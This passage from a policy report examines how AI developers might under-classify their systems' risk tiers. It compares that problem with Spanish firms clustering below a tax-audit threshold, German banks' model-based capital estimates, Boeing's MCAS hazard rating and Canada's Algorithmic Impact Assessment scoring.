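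When the correct tier is uncertain, a firm can also shop for advice. If three lawyers work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of concluding that a system belongs in the lower tier, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one will, and the firm can follow that one. The classification is then biased low, even though every lawyer gave an honest opinion. The AI Act has a separate rule against misclassifying a system to avoid its requirements, but an authority would struggle to prove that this was the firm's purpose.

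### How firms get into a lower tier

Most methods of under-classification involve describing a system differently, and few require an outright lie.

The easiest way to under-classify a system is to state its purpose narrowly. The company with the hiring tool could call it an aid for organising application files and leave out the word "ranks", while its sales staff go on showing customers the ranking. The 2026 amendments made the provider's wording more important for AI inside other products. Under them, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or add convenience don't count. A camera that stops a factory press when something is in the way may both protect workers and prevent jams. A provider that mentions only the jams is more likely to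 avoid the high-risk class. The Bertelsmann Stiftung interviews suggest that some companies already do something similar, by emphasising distinctions that the AI Act doesn't recognise and putting off a definite technical classification until the rules are clearer.

Developers can also under-classify a system by giving the final decision to a person who has no real chance to make it. Rules often treat a system more lightly if it only advises a human. But a recruiter who has to approve 400 of an AI tool's rankings in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will mostly agree with the tool. A civil society group in the Bertelsmann interviews saw a loophole here and gave the courts as an example, since the Act does not make clear when software contributes substantially to a judge's decision.

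A developer can also divide a system into parts. Suppose one module extracts facts from applications, another scores them and a third sorts the scores, and the complete tool harms 120 people a year. The tool belongs in tier 3, but if the developer attributes 40 of those people to each module and registers the modules separately, all three belong in tier 2. AI systems are often already divided this way, because one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it. The forklift maker Jungheinrich described this to the Bertelsmann researchers as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a provider can't give its customers all the information they need without knowing what they will use the system for. Each firm may then assess its own part honestly without anyone assessing the complete system.

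An impact estimate can depend as much on the choice of comparison as on the data. If the tool wrongly rejects 50 good applicants a year and recruiters working alone would have wrongly rejected 45, the developer can report five additional victims, which puts the tool in tier 1. Compared with a better hiring process that would have wrongly rejected only 20, the tool has 30 additional victims and falls in tier 2. Comparing a product with current practice is often reasonable, but the developer can choose the comparison after seeing the results.

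Finally, a firm can stay just below a threshold. The hiring company could treat each customer's copy as a separate system and license each one for 9,900 applications a year, just under the 10,000 at which the tool leaves tier 1. If a customer really stops at 9,900, that copy does less harm, so the rule's designers wanted some of this behaviour. But an authority that looks only at the numbers can't tell whether the firm has changed its product or only the way it documents it.

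### Spanish firms below a revenue line

There seem to be no measurements of how often AI developers under-classify their systems. The best comparable evidence comes from Spain, where a company's reported revenue determines how closely tax officials monitor it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied the country's Large Taxpayers Unit, which monitors companies that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Companies on either side of that threshold pay the same tax rates, file the same forms and go through the same computer checks, but those above it face more auditors per company, and more experienced ones. Companies that cluster just below the threshold are therefore probably trying to avoid the auditors.

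The working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), uses the accounts of about 285,000 companies with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. It estimates how many companies would have reported each revenue figure around €6 million if the line had not existed, by fitting a smooth curve to the number of companies at each revenue level outside that region. Far more companies than expected reported slightly under €6 million, and fewer reported slightly over. Companies in the affected range reported €94,000 less on average, about 1.6 per cent of revenue. Those that moved below the line reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less, or 4.6 to 8.7 per cent. By the paper's method, the ratio of €94,000 to €276,000 implies that about two thirds of the companies just above the line stayed there. Some may have been honest, and others may have found revenue too hard to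 hide.

Companies below the line reported high spending on materials but low wages relative to revenue. This fits false reporting, because overstating materials reduces taxable profit and understating wages reduces payroll tax. Some of these companies might really have sold less, but if that were the whole explanation, both ratios should have been low. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez don't treat the pattern as a causal estimate, but they consider it incompatible with a change in production alone.

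The clustering was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales between businesses leave records on both sides, so extra auditors have more to check and companies have more reason to avoid those auditors. The paper notes that taxpayers in rich countries mostly comply even though audits are rare, and cites research that attributes this to reports from third parties. AI developers face few such reports. A tax authority can compare a company's revenue with its customers' purchases, but an AI reviewer gets most of its information about a new system's purpose from the developer.

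In the paper's model, the chance of detection rises with the amount a firm conceals. Concealment also has costs of its own, such as keeping a second set of books or turning away customers who don't pay in cash. For a developer, the deterrence condition then becomes

S > p(u)F + K(u)

where u is the size of the misstatement and K(u) is the cost of maintaining it. The saving is the same however far below the boundary the system ends up, so the developer does best with the smallest misstatement that gets it across. Under-classified systems should therefore come mostly from just above a boundary, and a very dangerous system would need a large and risky lie to reach the bottom tier. This is somewhat reassuring for tiers that depend on a number. It is less so for tiers that depend on a description, because leaving out one phrase can take a system from the top tier to the bottom.

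### Why correcting for under-reporting can backfire

If a regulator knows that developers report about half the true harm, it could double every figure it receives. This kind of correction works when the bias is honest, as when officials habitually overrate firms' internal controls, because those officials aren't trying to reach a particular result. Developers are trying to reach one, so they will adjust their estimates once they know about the correction.

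In the country with the hiring tool, tier 3 begins above 100 victims a year. Before the correction, a developer whose system harms 150 people reports 75 and gets into tier 2. Once the regulator doubles the figures, a report of 75 counts as 150, so the developer has to report 50 or less to stay in tier 2. An honest developer whose system harms 60 people is now recorded at 120 and placed in tier 3. It can return to tier 2, where it belongs, only by under-reporting too. When the regulator notices that reports have fallen to a third of the truth, it may triple them, which raises the honest developer's figure to 180. The process stops only when larger misstatements become too risky or too expensive, and by then honest reporting puts a firm at a greater disadvantage than it did at the start.

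Giving the developer's figure less weight reduces the incentive to misreport. In the earlier model of review length, a regulator that trusted its assessor gave the estimate a weight of 0.94. At that weight, a developer that reports a tenth of its true impact shortens its review by 31 days, compared with only 17 days at a weight of 0.5. But a developer with a safe product also gains less from reporting truthfully, so the regulator would need information from another source.

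### Firms that classify high

Some firms have reasons to put a system in a higher tier than the rules require. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If its lawyers see a 1 per cent chance that the lower tier is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance that an authority would pursue the error, the expected fine is already €300,000, about the cost of compliance. Such a company might reasonably choose the higher tier whenever it has any real doubt. A firm may also choose the higher tier to avoid an expensive redesign if an authority later moves its product up.

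The extra cost can also be small for firms that already operate under strict rules. The online bank N26 told the Bertelsmann Stiftung researchers that the AI Act's assessment overlaps by roughly 90 per cent with the risk management rules for German banks. N26 was complaining about duplicated paperwork, but if such a bank can reuse its existing documents, classifying a doubtful system as high-risk adds little cost.

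Classifying high can also help sales. Interviewees said customers prefer large, established providers because they assume such companies comply with the law. Jungheinrich thought Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously but saw major shortcomings among smaller vendors. A small vendor might win some of that trust by voluntarily meeting the high-risk requirements. If each new hospital contract earns €100,000 in profit, three extra contracts would cover a compliance cost of €300,000.

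Other cautious firms stay out of the high-risk market entirely. Some people whom Renda and colleagues interviewed in 2021 said they might do this, and companies in the Bertelsmann study reported that it was happening. This reduces the number of both dangerous and useful products and leaves more of the market to firms that worry less about the rules.

Large companies generally have more to lose from a fine and can more easily afford compliance, so they are more likely to place their systems in a high tier, while small firms have more reason to choose a low one. A system's tier may then depend on its developer's size as well as its expected harm. Harmless products from careful companies would then take up the time of outside assessors, who are already overworked and too few, according to one chief executive in the Bertelsmann interviews.

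## Banks and aircraft makers that supplied their own risk estimates

Banks and aircraft makers supply risk estimates that affect how strictly regulators treat them. Both industries keep good records of what goes wrong, so researchers and investigators have compared some of the estimates with outcomes. German banks predicted too few loan defaults when the prediction determined how much capital they needed. Boeing underrated the danger of a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

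### How a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. Shareholders take the first losses when borrowers default, so regulators require a minimum amount of capital. Banks have a reason to hold little capital because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international capital rules. Its 1988 rules required capital equal to 8 per cent of almost any loan to a company, regardless of how likely the company was to default.

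The next version, which Germany adopted in 2007, let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. The bank sorts borrowers into grades and estimates, from its own records, what share of each grade will default within a year. It enters that share into the regulators' formula, which gives the required capital. Some banks also estimate how much they would lose in a default.

For a typical €10 million company loan with a predicted default rate of 1 per cent, a bank must hold about €739,000 of capital. A prediction of 0.5 per cent lowers the requirement to €557,000. Across €10 billion of such loans, the lower prediction reduces the requirement by €182 million.

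### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) uses data on individual German loans to compare predicted default rates with actual ones. German banks adopted the model-based rules in stages, so for some years they had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. Predicted default rates for loans under the new rules were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Under the Basel formula, a bank that predicts a default rate of 0.5 per cent when the actual rate is 1 to 1.5 per cent holds a quarter to a third too little capital.

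The recession can't easily explain why the banks' default predictions were too low, even if the banks had innocently built their models on data from good years. It also hit borrowers whose loans were under the traditional rules, where default predictions didn't affect the capital requirement. A companion paper, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which uses Germany's national credit register, found no such error in the predictions for those loans.

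Behn and colleagues found that loans made under the new rules required less capital than loans made under the old ones, but defaulted more often and lost more money. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. This doesn't prove that anyone altered a model to get a low estimate, because a bank can also get one by choosing whichever of several defensible models requires the least capital. In either case, the interest rate seems to have reflected risk that the official estimate left out.

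### Trading losses above the reported limit

Banks also use models to estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. Under rules from 1996, a bank reported its "value at risk", a loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Its required capital was at least three times this figure, scaled up to cover ten days. If the estimate was accurate, the bank's losses should exceed it on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. If they exceeded it on five days, the multiplier rose from 3 to 3.4, and it kept rising to a maximum of 4 at ten days.

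Suppose a bank's daily profits follow a bell curve and it reports 20 per cent less risk than it has. It should expect about eight violations, which raise the multiplier to 3.75. Its requirement is then 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 times its true value at risk, the same as an honest bank's, so it saves nothing once the higher multiplier applies. If it reports 40 per cent less, it should expect about 20 violations, but the multiplier is capped at 4. Its requirement is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times its true value at risk, a fifth less than an honest bank's. The saving keeps growing with the misstatement after the automatic penalty reaches its maximum. Only the supervisor's power to reject the model deters a misstatement that large, and the bank keeps the saving until the violations accumulate.

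*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe had substantially more violations in the quarter after their equity fell. A bank that is short of equity gains the most from a low capital requirement, because raising new money from shareholders is expensive at such times. The paper's 2014 first draft reported three times as many violations after a fall of one standard deviation in equity, but the published abstract doesn't give a multiple.

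Turbulent markets could produce some of this pattern without any dishonesty, because they cause losses that reduce equity and also make models built on calmer data underestimate risk. To test whether incentives played a role, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and their results supported a causal link with the incentive to save capital. The researchers also found that underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress. This is weaker evidence of intent, since models built in good faith also fail then, but such underreporting is a problem for supervisors whatever its cause.

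### Floors under the models

After the financial crisis of 2007–9, regulators still let banks use their own risk models but limited how much the models could reduce required capital. The Basel Committee added an output floor, which stops a bank from using its models to count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard rules. A separate leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 per cent of everything the bank has lent or invested, whatever the risk.

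The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 per cent in 2025 and is due to raise it to 72.5 per cent in 2030. Britain scheduled its version for January 2027. US federal banking agencies proposed a new package of capital rules in March 2026, according to a post by the law firm Simpson Thacher on a Columbia Law School blog.

Critics commonly object that such crude measures reward risk-taking within a category. Suppose every loan a bank makes is for €10 million and requires €800,000 of capital under the standard rules. The full floor is then €580,000 a loan. If the true default rate is 0.1 per cent, the formula would require only €237,000, but the bank must hold €580,000. It could switch to borrowers with a default rate of 0.5 per cent and charge them more interest without changing its requirement. A leverage ratio on its own would be cruder still, since it requires €300,000 whether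 the borrower is a solid manufacturer or a company close to bankruptcy.

The floor also leaves some reward for underreporting. A bank whose loans actually default at 1 per cent can cut its requirement from €739,000 to €580,000 by predicting a lower rate, though an even lower prediction would not reduce it further. On these numbers, the floor removes most of the benefit of a large misstatement but little of the benefit of a small one.

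Behn and colleagues argue that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability, and report that the total credit risk of financial institutions rose after the reform. Their evidence against the models is strong, but they have less evidence about how banks would behave under very simple rules. The models did have some of the intended effect. The companion paper found that banks using them became more sensitive to predicted default risk when deciding how much to lend. Combining the models with a floor seems easier to defend than using either alone, because the models discourage loans that the bank itself rates as risky and the floor limits the gain from rating them as safe. Sizova proposes another approach, based on a mathematical model in which the regulator sets capital requirements and penalties together so that reporting truthfully is in a bank's interest.

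### The hazard category of a flight-control function

In aircraft certification, a manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and rates the effects of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how much proof the manufacturer needs. A minor failure requires no numerical analysis. A hazardous one must have a probability below about one in ten million per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, the limit is one in a billion, and a single fault must not be able to cause it.

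The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

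Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It rated a false activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in some more extreme conditions, but not catastrophic, so the rules allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. These ratings assumed that pilots would notice a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree by then.

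For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities could find no study that supported the official guidance on pilots' reaction times. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The team also criticized how Boeing had reached the one-in-ten-million figure. Boeing had factored in a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself only had to meet a limit of one in 10,000. The team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help choose test flights and didn't belong in this calculation.

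The rating also affected who reviewed the system. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first reviewed the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated them to Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) states that the FAA would have examined MCAS more closely if Boeing had classified it as safety-critical. Instead, officials concentrated on areas they considered high-risk, such as the larger engines and the landing gear, according to an inspector general's investigation described in The Nation (Thailand)'s *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

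This arrangement was circular because the FAA relied partly on Boeing's description of a system to decide whether to check that description. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers describe every functional change to the FAA as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating. It still considered delegation, which most aviation authorities use, compatible with safety if the regulator stays involved.

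### How MCAS grew after the assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. During flight tests, the MAX's handling was also unacceptable near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds. A single activation could now move the stabilizer by about 2.5 degrees, up from about 0.6. Much of the change was new values in a software table.

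The safety assessment covered revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment, so MCAS kept its old classification even though it had become much more powerful. The plans Boeing had filed with the FAA didn't describe the extension to low speed either.

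Boeing had also analysed a worst case, in which one of the aircraft's two angle sensors failed and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it didn't repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed what false readings from a single sensor could now do, which was less extreme but more likely. Boeing had assumed that several false activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct each in turn. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019.

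### Error, pressure and concealment

Much of this could have been honest error. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft focused on the parts that had changed, and the angle sensors had not, so the process did not lead anyone to examine how they would interact with MCAS. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. Republican leaders of the House committee likewise blamed the assumptions, in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves & Graves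 Statement*.

There is also good evidence of commercial pressure. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". Employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. The description was technically correct, so the case shows that a system can be under-classified without anyone lying. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the employees representing the FAA who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

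The evidence of concealment is more disputed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA about this, but acknowledged that the rules did not require Boeing to do so. In 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

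Boeing replied that it had told regulators about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it new. Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in test flights knew about the redesign, while certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said they did not. The committee's Democratic staff wrote in their report that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS from regulators but had played the system down. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) states more narrowly that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

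### The 2020 reform of delegation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the company employees who act for it and assigns advisers to them, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with those employees' work. The agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about a critical design feature. This rule addresses the MCAS failure most directly, since the hazard ratings depended on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

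A Senate Commerce Committee report issued after the new law, drawing on whistleblowers, describes understaffed FAA offices and a continuing risk of undue pressure on the employees who represent the agency. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule for changed aircraft to deal properly with new technology.

### What carries over to AI

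An AI developer that classifies its own system is in much the same position as the banks and Boeing, because it both makes the estimate and pays for any extra scrutiny. The German loans are the most useful comparison, since the banks' risk estimates were too low where they affected capital requirements and accurate where they did not. If AI developers behave similarly, their estimates will be least reliable when used to set a tier. A regulator could look for numbers the developer produced for other purposes, such as test results, the damages it agrees to cover in contracts or the price it pays for insurance. These would indicate risk in the way the interest rate on a loan does.

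Checking estimates against outcomes carries over to AI much less well. If a bank predicts that 1 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default in a year and the true rate is 1.5 per cent, about 150 will default instead of 100. That is far too many to attribute to chance, unless something like a recession hit many borrowers at once. Suppose that developers of ten powerful AI systems each put the yearly chance of a severe accident at one in 1,000, when the truth is one in 100. The chance of no such accident involving any of the ten systems in five years is 60 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the developers had been right. A regulator would therefore learn very little about the estimates' accuracy from five years without a severe accident.

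More ordinary AI harms are closer to loan defaults because they are frequent enough to count. A hiring tool processes thousands of applications, and a regulator could count its mistakes in a sample of rejected applicants if someone followed up with them. For severe and rare harms, regulators are closer to the FAA's position before the first crash, when anyone could check only the assumptions behind a rating.

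## Questionnaires that score impact

A questionnaire replaces one large estimate with dozens of smaller answers. Staff at a Canadian government department answer questions such as whose data an AI system uses and how easily someone can reverse its decisions, instead of predicting how many people it will harm in a year. Each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the total determines the tier. A reviewer can check many of these answers individually, and they are easier to check than a single estimate such as the hiring company's 50 people a year. But people can still answer in their own favour, and the points may not reflect expected harm.

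### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions covers systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision. Such a decision could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get unemployment benefits. Before using such software, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, in six groups.

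| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more) deducts 15 per cent from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The main requirements below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

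| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

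The all-or-nothing deduction can lower a system's impact level. A raw score of 95 is 56 per cent of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction reduces it to about 81, or 48 per cent, which is Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. A department with 61 mitigation points could get this result by earning one more.

Departments complete the assessment when they start designing a system and again before launch, and they must update it if the system's functions or scope change. If they don't know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is hard to defend, because poor information usually calls for more review, but here it can only lower the score. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) does give "unsure" as an option for a few questions, such as whether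 the training data represent the people the system will affect.

### How the points relate to harm

The Canadian score adds points from separate groups instead of multiplying probability by severity, so complicated data can count for more than serious consequences. A system that gets the maximum on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere scores 52, or 31 per cent, which puts it in Level II. A system with no impact points but the maximum for data, system and algorithm scores 87, or 51 per cent, which puts it in Level III. Real systems are unlikely to be this lopsided, because those that make serious decisions about people usually need sensitive data too.

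The score also does not reflect how many people a system affects. In the 2025 wording, departments report the proportion of their clients to whom the system will apply, but not the number. A tool that handles all 300 applications to a small programme could get the same score as one that handles all 300,000 to a large programme, although the second would do about a thousand times as much harm at the same error rate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does suggest reassessing systems more often where volumes are high.

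### A benefits model just below the line

One published assessment had a score close enough to a boundary between impact levels that a single answer could have changed the level. Canada's unemployment insurance programme has to recalculate a claim whenever new information arrives, which creates about 300,000 work items a year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning model that sorts old claims by whether recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The programme can then close the "no change" claims and direct its officers to the others.

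The model scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. The form seems to match an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is 24 per cent, while 33 points would be 26 per cent and fall in Level II.

The department answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, which scored zero points. That answer is doubtful because the model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and the department reported further down the form that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations. The older edition had two questions about the algorithm, worth six points together. If each was worth three, a "yes" would have raised the score to 33 and put the model in Level II. The mitigation score was too low for the deduction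 with either answer. At Level II, the department would have needed to get an expert review, notify claimants and analyze the effects on different groups of people.

Other answers are questionable too. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had lost their jobs, and that the model would have little or no effect on their economic interests. It said the model identified "no change" claims with 90 per cent accuracy and that the worst case was closing the claim of someone who was owed more. If 90 per cent means that one in ten closed claims is wrong, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid.

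The department had a reasonable case for Level I, though, because these claims were in a backlog, officers would check a random sample of the closed ones, and anyone who asked about a claim would get a full recalculation. The department may have answered every question honestly. Its assessment shows how much the tier can depend on what someone means by "difficult to explain".

Later changes to the wording should help. On the older form, departments stated what the impact on people "will likely be", which invites an answer about the typical case. The 2025 version changes this to "could have" and adds a question about the effect on people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, such as the claimant who was owed more.

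### The published record in Canada

Departments were slow to publish assessments. More than a year after the rules took effect, The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, found two tools with completed assessments. It found no more when it checked some months later. By August 2024 the total was 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. Its *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half covered immigration systems and that IT departments often ran the early assessments. IT staff may know less about the people the software affects than about how it works.

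In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Of the registered systems, 86 per cent are for internal use, so many probably don't affect anyone's legal rights. Some of the rest may predate the rules or still be in development. For these reasons, and because the counts of systems and assessments are more than a year apart, comparing them doesn't show that hundreds of assessments are missing. But departments judge for themselves whether a system is covered, and an outsider who finds no assessment can't tell whether the department broke the rules.

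The government has found weaknesses in its own oversight. In consultations for the directive's third review, people outside the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for stronger oversight and for assessments that were better and easier to find. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then required departments to publish assessments before launching a system. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that departments submit a signed summary of how they comply. The current tool includes an approval step. The immigration department told parliament in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) that it had never been found in breach of the directive. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the Secretariat was still proposing ways to verify it a year later.

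Peer review is the main outside check on the answers. A reviewer's form, *Complete the review checklist*, includes questions on whether the documents support the department's answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. But peer review is mandatory only for Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's (2025) guide for reviewers. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore doesn't need the review that might have caught the error. The FAA had the same problem with Boeing's hazard ratings.

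### Grids of likelihood and severity

Many organisations use a simpler scoring method called a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such a grid can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

Suppose a regulator rates systems on a two-by-two grid of likelihood and severity. Likelihood counts as high above 50 per cent, and severity above $500,000. A system gets a high rating if both are high, a medium rating if only one is, and a low rating if neither is.

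| System | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $50,000 | $35,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| C | 5% | $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

System B gets the lowest rating because it falls slightly below both cutoffs, even though its expected harm is four times that of either other system. In the earlier model of review length, a fourfold difference in expected harm justified 20 extra days of review, but these ratings would give the extra days to the wrong systems. Ranking the three systems at random would do better, since it would put B last only a third of the time.

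Cox found that grids perform worst when likelihood falls as severity rises, as it does across these three systems, and called them "worse than useless" in such cases. Many technologies follow this pattern, with frequent small failures and rare large ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a grid from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

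Adding more cells makes a grid more precise but doesn't remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's central result. If every risk with a high rating must have more expected harm than every risk with a low rating, no cell in the column for the lowest likelihoods can have a high rating, because likelihoods in that column go down to zero and so does expected harm. With two further conditions about how ratings change across the grid, Cox proves that the whole column must have a low rating. On a five-by-five grid with equal steps, that column includes every probability up to 20 per cent. A system with a one-in-ten chance of the worst outcome on the scale would therefore get the lowest rating.

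A designer could give a high rating to the corner of a risk grid that covers rare catastrophes. Some almost impossible events would then outrank likelier ones with more expected harm, though a cautious regulator might accept that. Grids also work better when the likelier harms are the more severe ones. But an assessor who has usable figures for both likelihood and severity can avoid these errors by multiplying them. If the figures are little better than guesses, a grid rating makes them look more reliable than they are.

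### Hiring tools in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers answer a single question instead of calculating a score. They decide whether their automated tool for screening candidates substantially assists or replaces human judgement. If it does, they must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm whose recruiters see the AI ranking alongside each application can decide that the ranking is one factor among several and that the law doesn't apply.

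For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required postings. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. An employer with no posting may be ignoring its duties, but it may also not use such a tool, or may have judged that its tool is not covered by the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". It makes the law very hard to evaluate, because the figures could be the same even if every employer complied.

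An auditor with official powers can find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection agency had enforced the law. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so they have little reason to complain. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These were not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the agency's count was low partly because of how it had looked.

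### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies also classify their own systems. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal.

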